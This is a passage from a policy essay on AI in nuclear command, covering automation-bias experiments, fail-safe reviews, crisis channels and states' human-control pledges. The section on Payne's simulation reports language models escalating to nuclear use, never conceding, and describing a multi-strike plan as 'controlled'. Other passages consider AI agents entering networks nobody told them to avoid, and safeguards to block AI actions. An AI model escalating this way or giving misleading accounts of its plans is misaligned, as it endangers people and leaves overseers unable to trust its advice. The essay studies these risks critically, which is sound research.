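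The case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is more disputed. Hays cites it as an example of automation leaving people too little time to deliberate. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If this account is right, the crew would have done better to trust the system.

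Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

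How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, and learn its limits as they come to know more.

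These percentages measure reliance on advice, which is sensible when the advice is good. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because on average they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%. They switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with a worse view of the aircraft, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

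Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
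| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow the AI into a mistake. The estimates in the last row allow for differences in practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the gap. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a person or a machine. This is encouraging because it suggests they cared more about whether the adviser was reliable than whether it was human.

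Training may not fully explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and AI became much more familiar in between. The cadets had also chosen military careers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. That figure probably overstates the problem. They analysed almost exactly as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

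*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) isolates the effect of time more directly by comparing how people who assess tissue samples use AI advice on medical images with and without time pressure. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made people give the AI's estimate more weight, and their errors appeared to become worse when the AI was wrong. AI advice also seemed to reduce the general harm that time pressure did to their work. If the same held for missile warning, an AI tool would usually help a hurried crew but would do the most damage when someone had corrupted its data.

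### How far the results apply to nuclear crews

Nuclear crews train for their work, follow checklists and can call other command posts. The West Point results suggest that such training helps. The officers who recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did so partly by comparing sensors, but none of the participants in these experiments could check a second source or ask a colleague.

In other ways, the crews have a harder task than the participants did. The participants learned during practice whether they were right, and in the easier rounds they could check the AI's advice against the picture. A warning officer has never seen a real nuclear attack and may have no picture to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a new AI tool gives no false alarms for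 ten years, crews may be out of practice at doubting it when it makes a mistake.

The aircraft experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice. The other kind, in which people do nothing because the machine gave no alert, would matter if an attacker hid a launch.

As with sensors that share a fault, having several people check a warning helps less if they all look at the same screen. If three officers each had an 8.3% chance of accepting a false warning, and judged independently, all three would accept about one false warning in 1,750. If they all relied on the same software and on each other's confidence, the chance of all three accepting it could be close to 8.3%.

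Presidents may be more likely than crews to rely too much on AI. They have usually had little practice with warning systems, and many probably know something about AI but haven't studied its faults. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with that sort of knowledge relied on AI most. But a president has stronger reasons to hesitate than any survey participant, and no experiment has reproduced those reasons.

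### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A leader might also ask AI what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models reason in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

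On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Under the rules, accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintentional.

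Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, were part of 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The table counts each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
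|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model ever made a concession, but models sometimes chose less violent actions than before, so the Irregular Warfare Center commentary's claim that they never de-escalated is wrong.

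Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a stated deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce such an uneven split only about three times in a thousand. Its share of wins also rose, from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline. But Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. The deadline scenarios included fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival, which might have made a player more aggressive even without a deadline.

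The deadlines set a turn after which a loss was final. This resembles one part of a missile warning, in which a president may feel pressure to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. But the deadlines did not give the models less time to think, so they cannot show what happens when someone has three minutes instead of ten.

The rules probably encouraged nuclear use as well. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. Some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding. He expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have.

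The most useful result for machine advice is how much GPT-5.2's behaviour changed between scenarios. An official who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious, and might have been badly surprised by its behaviour under a deadline. Its explanations would have given little warning. On one turn it described a plan for multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled", and an accident then turned the plan into all-out war. Anyone who wants to use a model for crisis advice should therefore test it under deadlines too.

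The simulation provides much less evidence about leaders. Payne suggests that human fear, which helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, may be part of the reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, and that models may lack it. No person in the simulation read the models' advice or decided whether to follow it. To measure the effect of such advice, researchers would need to run the same crisis with human players, giving only some of them a model to consult.

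The Irregular Warfare Center commentary raises the possibility that such simulations influence leaders long before a crisis. If software recommends a first strike in six of ten planning games, officials may remember that number when a real warning comes, even if the number was mostly a result of the game's rules.

During a missile warning, the president might not have time to read the advice. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 per side per turn. At 250 words a minute, reading the reasoning behind one recommendation would take almost five of the president's seven minutes. In practice the president would get a one-line summary and have to trust it or ignore it.

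## Ways to give decision-makers more time

Leaders get more time to judge a missile warning if they can decide later or if the steps before the decision take less time. Governments can also try to stop attackers from slowing those steps, and can promise that a person will decide in whatever time remains. Faster assessment might add a minute or two to the seven in Blair's timeline, but a president who didn't need to launch the silo missiles before they were destroyed could have hours.

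### Moving the deadline

Suppose a president plans to retaliate only with weapons that survive an attack, and the command posts that can reach the submarines keep working for six hours after the first warheads land at minute 27. The deadline is then minute 387. If it takes 20 minutes to send the order and prepare the submarines' missiles, and the earlier steps take as long as before, the president has:

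*387 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 20 = 357 minutes*

The six hours and the 20 minutes are invented, but command posts that lasted only one hour would still leave 57 minutes.

This works only if enough weapons survive, along with someone authorised to use them and a link to their crews. The United States already has submarines at sea, aircraft that can relay orders to them, and a legal order of succession. Hays argues that new equipment alone will not make nuclear command resilient, and that its governance also needs urgent attention. The work is expensive. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, puts planned US spending on modernisation at $1.7 trillion, though part of that pays for new silo missiles, which do not relieve the time pressure.

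In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls on nuclear states to move away from postures that require prompt retaliation, and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. William Perry, US defense secretary in the 1990s, wanted to scrap US silo-based missiles because a president who launched them on a false alarm could not call them back.

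Supporters of launching under attack answer that the option deters a first strike. They also argue that the silos force an attacker to use many warheads. The United States has about 400 silo missiles, so aiming two warheads at each would take 800. Without the silos, a much smaller attack on submarine and bomber bases could destroy all US nuclear forces except the submarines at sea and any bombers already in the air. This is a good reason to keep the silos, but it doesn't require a president to launch the missiles within minutes, because the attacker has to use the 800 warheads either way.

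Nobody could check a promise not to launch under attack, since the missiles, crews and codes would look the same as before. An attacker would still have to worry about hitting empty silos, so the promise would probably weaken American deterrence only slightly. For the same reason, it would do little to reassure Russia or China. The main benefit would come from changing American plans and training so that nobody expected the president to decide in seven minutes.

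Better tracking of nuclear forces could again leave leaders with little time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that AI may help countries detect or follow each other's nuclear forces, and that a country which doubted its ability to retaliate might build more weapons. Its leaders might also feel that they had to use their submarines before an enemy found them.

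Waiting is riskiest for states with small arsenals. If every silo is destroyed, a country with 400 warheads in silos and 600 at sea keeps 60% of its arsenal, while a country with 40 in silos and ten on trucks keeps at most 20%. How long the leaders of a smaller nuclear state are willing to wait depends partly on what they expect a stronger rival to do. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, who is leading a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy, wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an adversary's nuclear weapons as possible in a massive strike. If the United States relied on it less, leaders in Beijing or Pyongyang would have less reason to launch quickly. But Colby also wants more credible options for using tactical nuclear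 weapons in a regional war, and Kimball warned that nobody could guarantee that such a war would stay limited.

### Separate networks, spare links and manual fallbacks

A state can also protect the decision time it already has by giving nuclear warning its own satellites. An enemy in a conventional war would then have less reason to attack them, and more sensors would still be working when a missile warning came. But the state would have to pay for a second set of satellites, ground stations and crews, and conventional commanders would lose useful data. Schneider's analysis suggests that separate hubs also make a more tempting target for someone planning a first strike. A cheaper compromise would be to keep one warning feed and one route for orders separate from everything else, so that crews always had something independent to check against.

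Separate wiring would not protect leaders from bad information about the rest of the war. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most consequential AI risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, even if no one gives it authority over nuclear weapons. He included conventional intelligence and planning systems as well as nuclear ones. A president who has spent a week reading reports from these systems will interpret a missile warning in light of those reports.

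Backup communication links need to differ in type, because one flaw in shared software can stop them all. A buried cable, a satellite and a radio relay on an aircraft share few weaknesses, but the state then has to buy, staff and update three systems.

Manual fallbacks include voice calls, printed codes and crews who can read a single radar's own display. In the earlier ten-minute example, staff spent four minutes rechecking a doubtful feed. If another crew had already been watching the radar directly, a phone call might have resolved the doubt in one minute. But fallbacks are usually slower than the software they replace, so a crew that wrongly suspects a working system and abandons it loses time. Crews also forget procedures they never practise, so fallbacks need regular exercises.

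### The trade between resilience, efficiency and control

Designers of a nuclear command system want it to keep working under attack, to be quick and affordable, and to obey only proper orders. Improving one of these usually makes another worse, as with the rule for who can order a launch.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of reaching each official in time. Officials who are reached judge independently, always approve retaliation for a real attack, and wrongly approve it for 5% of false warnings. These numbers are invented.

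| Who has to approve | Retaliation after a real attack | Launch on a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 4.5% |
| Either of two officials | 99% | 8.8% |
| Both of two officials | 81% | 0.2% |
| Any two of three officials | 97% | 0.6% |

Letting either of two officials order a launch makes the system harder to disable but nearly doubles the risk of a false launch. Requiring both to agree makes a false launch very unlikely, but an attacker can block retaliation by cutting off just one of them. Requiring any two of three officials to agree helps guard against both problems, but it is the least efficient option because staff have to connect and brief three people within minutes. Its benefit also shrinks if all three hear the same mistaken briefing.

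Leaders may not want such a rule. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, sorts the safeguards of nuclear command by what they protect. Authentication codes ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force an attacker can take over by compromising one command post. Other safeguards check the order itself, by requiring more than one party to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse an illegal one. Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, which protect their control, but often to resist checks on their own orders. Since commanders typically have to agree to any such check, a state that is well protected against hackers may still have little protection against a president's hurried decision.

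### Fail-safe reviews

States can look for these weaknesses before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, promotes fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Congress required such a review in a defence act for 2022. The review, completed in 2024, covered all US nuclear systems and was the first in more than 30 years, according to NTI.

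In September 2026, Isabelle Williams called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI makes doubtful: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it. She also notes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. In a review, the two groups could work together to trace, for example, which AI tools handle warning data before it reaches the president.

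NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that the reviews need no negotiation or agreement between states, which is a considerable advantage now that arms control talks have stalled. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) supports regular reviews for similar reasons. NTI and its partners have held workshops on the idea with experts and officials from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but not Russia.

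The main weakness of a fail-safe review is that outsiders cannot tell how thorough it was or whether the government acted on it. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, which would give reviewers something to test. Proving that a whole system meets such a ceiling would be very hard. As a rule of thumb, after *n* years without an accident, people can be about 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need:

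*3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 years*

Reviewers would have to test the parts and calculate how failures might combine. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no existing simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, so their estimate would be uncertain. A ceiling would still help reviewers compare two designs and reject the clearly worse one.

### Agreeing not to attack nuclear command

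States could also agree to rule out cyber intrusions into each other's nuclear command systems, as Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014. If rivals kept to such an agreement, warning crews would have fewer reasons to distrust their screens, and investigators would have fewer intrusions to investigate during a crisis.

Negotiators would have to choose between banning attacks and banning all intrusions. A ban on attacks alone would let spying continue, but spies and attackers need much the same access. Without seeing the intruder's secret tools and orders, inspectors who found code that copied files and accepted outside instructions could not tell whether the next instruction would be to copy another file or to erase the disk.

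A ban on all intrusions is clearer, because any intruder would be breaking it. But states would have to give up intelligence that sometimes reassures them, such as evidence that a rival's forces are not preparing to launch. They would also have to specify which networks the ban covered, which would show an attacker where to look. The ban could also protect much of a rival's conventional command system, and a victim might still not know who had broken it.

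States would be strongly tempted to cheat. In the war game by Schneider and colleagues, more than 80% of the teams that had a cyber weapon against nuclear command used it in the second scenario. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that limits on AI in nuclear systems are hard to verify and argues for limits that states impose on themselves. The same approach could work for cyber operations if, for instance, a government required the head of state to approve any entry into a foreign nuclear network. This rule would not bind other states, but it would prevent a junior team from causing a crisis without its leaders knowing. It will become more important as intelligence services use AI agents that choose their own routes through a network, because an agent could enter a nuclear system that nobody had told it to avoid.

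### Crisis channels

A leader who sees a possible attack could ask the other side about it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between their leaders took hours. In 1988 they agreed to announce long-range missile tests at least 24 hours in advance. Such notice can save minutes of assessment, but only if it reaches the radar crews. Norway gave notice before launching a scientific rocket in 1995, but the message never reached Russian radar crews. They reported the rocket as a possible attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

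American and Chinese leaders took a small step towards better channels in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. This AI channel could help if, say, a company's AI agent broke into a military network and one government wanted to explain that it had not ordered the attack.

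Existing links between leaders might fail just when they are needed. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, is working on CATALINK, a resilient global communications system intended to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). Leaders would exchange short messages on a simple device with hardware and software that every government could inspect, over a network that could send the messages by many different routes. The system would therefore address broken links and doubts about whether a message is genuine, two of the problems that cyber operations create.

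Better equipment cannot make the other side answer, or answer honestly. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A leader who had launched a real attack would also have reason to claim it was a test. During a missile warning, leaders would probably have time for only one exchange, including translation. Crisis channels are therefore likely to help more in the days before a warning, when leaders can explain a troop movement or an intrusion before the other side treats it as evidence of an attack.

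### What nuclear states have promised about human control

The measures described so far would give decision-makers more time or protect the time they have. Most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has instead been about who makes the decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet the group reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by seven nuclear states. Several of the statements come from national reports to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

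| State | Statement | What the state promised or supported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NPT report, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | People take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons systems stay under human control |
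| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons "at all times" |
| France | NPT report, 2026, citing a joint paper of August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports meaningful human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges other nuclear states to endorse it |

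Russia had made no such commitment when Schwartz and Horowitz chose it for their experiment, so its report to the conference is new. The report's wording, which the fact sheet gives in an unofficial machine translation, is also among the loosest, because a human role can be decisive without a person approving every launch. Russia has opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition.

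The American and French statements cover both informing a decision and making it, as does the joint paper of August 2022, which Britain also signed. India's statement covers only making the decision. An AI system that filtered warning data with nobody checking it would be compatible with India's wording but hard to reconcile with that of the other three countries.

The list does not include North Korea or Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers would carry out orders they already have, with no machine involved. Either way, the law is the clearest public example of a state planning to respond to an attack on nuclear command without waiting for its leader to decide.

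American law puts fairly weak limits on AI in nuclear decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to act deliberately when they carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. This policy does not cover the information behind the decision. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had banned agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and commanders accountable. The replacement removed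 an explicit public ban, but it probably does not signal a change of policy, because the administration had repeated its human-in-the-loop promise only a month earlier.

The best-known international statement dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers it a diplomatic win but "wouldn't call it an agreement", because each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

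Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed similar issues in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and the description comes from an American official's television interview. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

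Progress at the United Nations has been slower. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an informal meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices on military AI and its implications for peace and security. The General Assembly had proposed the meeting in resolution 80/58 of December 2025, and that month it also adopted a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Neither resolution binds states or gives leaders more time to decide.

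### Making human control testable

Most of the promises in the table would be satisfied even if an official had 20 seconds to approve a launch, saw only an AI system's summary, and expected to lose their job for refusing, because a human would still be in the loop. None of the promises specifies how much time the person must have, whether they must see independent information, or whether they can safely refuse.

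SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity on what states mean by "human in the loop", "human control" and similar terms. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting the principle into practice. The association had already warned in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that existing efforts did not adequately cover AI systems that support decisions. Keating (2026) makes a similar case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, citing CNN's September report on false AI intelligence about a Chinese ship during the US war with Iran. Even a person with full authority over a decision can approve a disastrous action if all the information they have is false.

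The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the November issue of its journal *Arms Control Today*, argues that states need cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball had listed some possible safeguards in September. He wants the major nuclear states to commit to effective human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and their military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations. Independent auditors would check that they follow best practice. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for example, block an AI agent's message to a missile crew unless a person had approved it. Designers would have to protect the firebreak, because an attacker who could trigger it could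 block genuine orders.

A government could test all three missing conditions in exercises. To test the time available, it could set a minimum and record how many minutes remained after the president's briefing. Under Blair's time budget, the other steps already take longer than the time available when a missile comes from a nearby submarine. A strict minimum would therefore mean giving up on launching the silo missiles in that case, which is a change in force posture.

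To test whether crews have independent information, organisers could feed false warnings into one system and see whether crews caught them using another. By the same rule of thumb, if crews rejected 60 false warnings in a row, the government could be about 95% confident that they would accept fewer than one in 20. Running 60 exercises is feasible, unlike waiting 30,000 years, though crews may be more sceptical when they suspect an exercise. An official's power to refuse is harder to test. Organisers could check that nothing launches when an official says no or fails to answer, but they cannot easily reproduce the fear of being wrong about a real attack.

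Other states would have trouble confirming any of this. The ChinaTalk speaker says each country's military use of AI is a well-kept secret, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. A government could publish its minimum number of minutes and the share of false warnings its crews rejected without revealing how its systems work. Rivals would have to take the figures on trust, but the government's own legislature and auditors could check them. The extra minutes would benefit its leaders even if no one abroad believed the figures.
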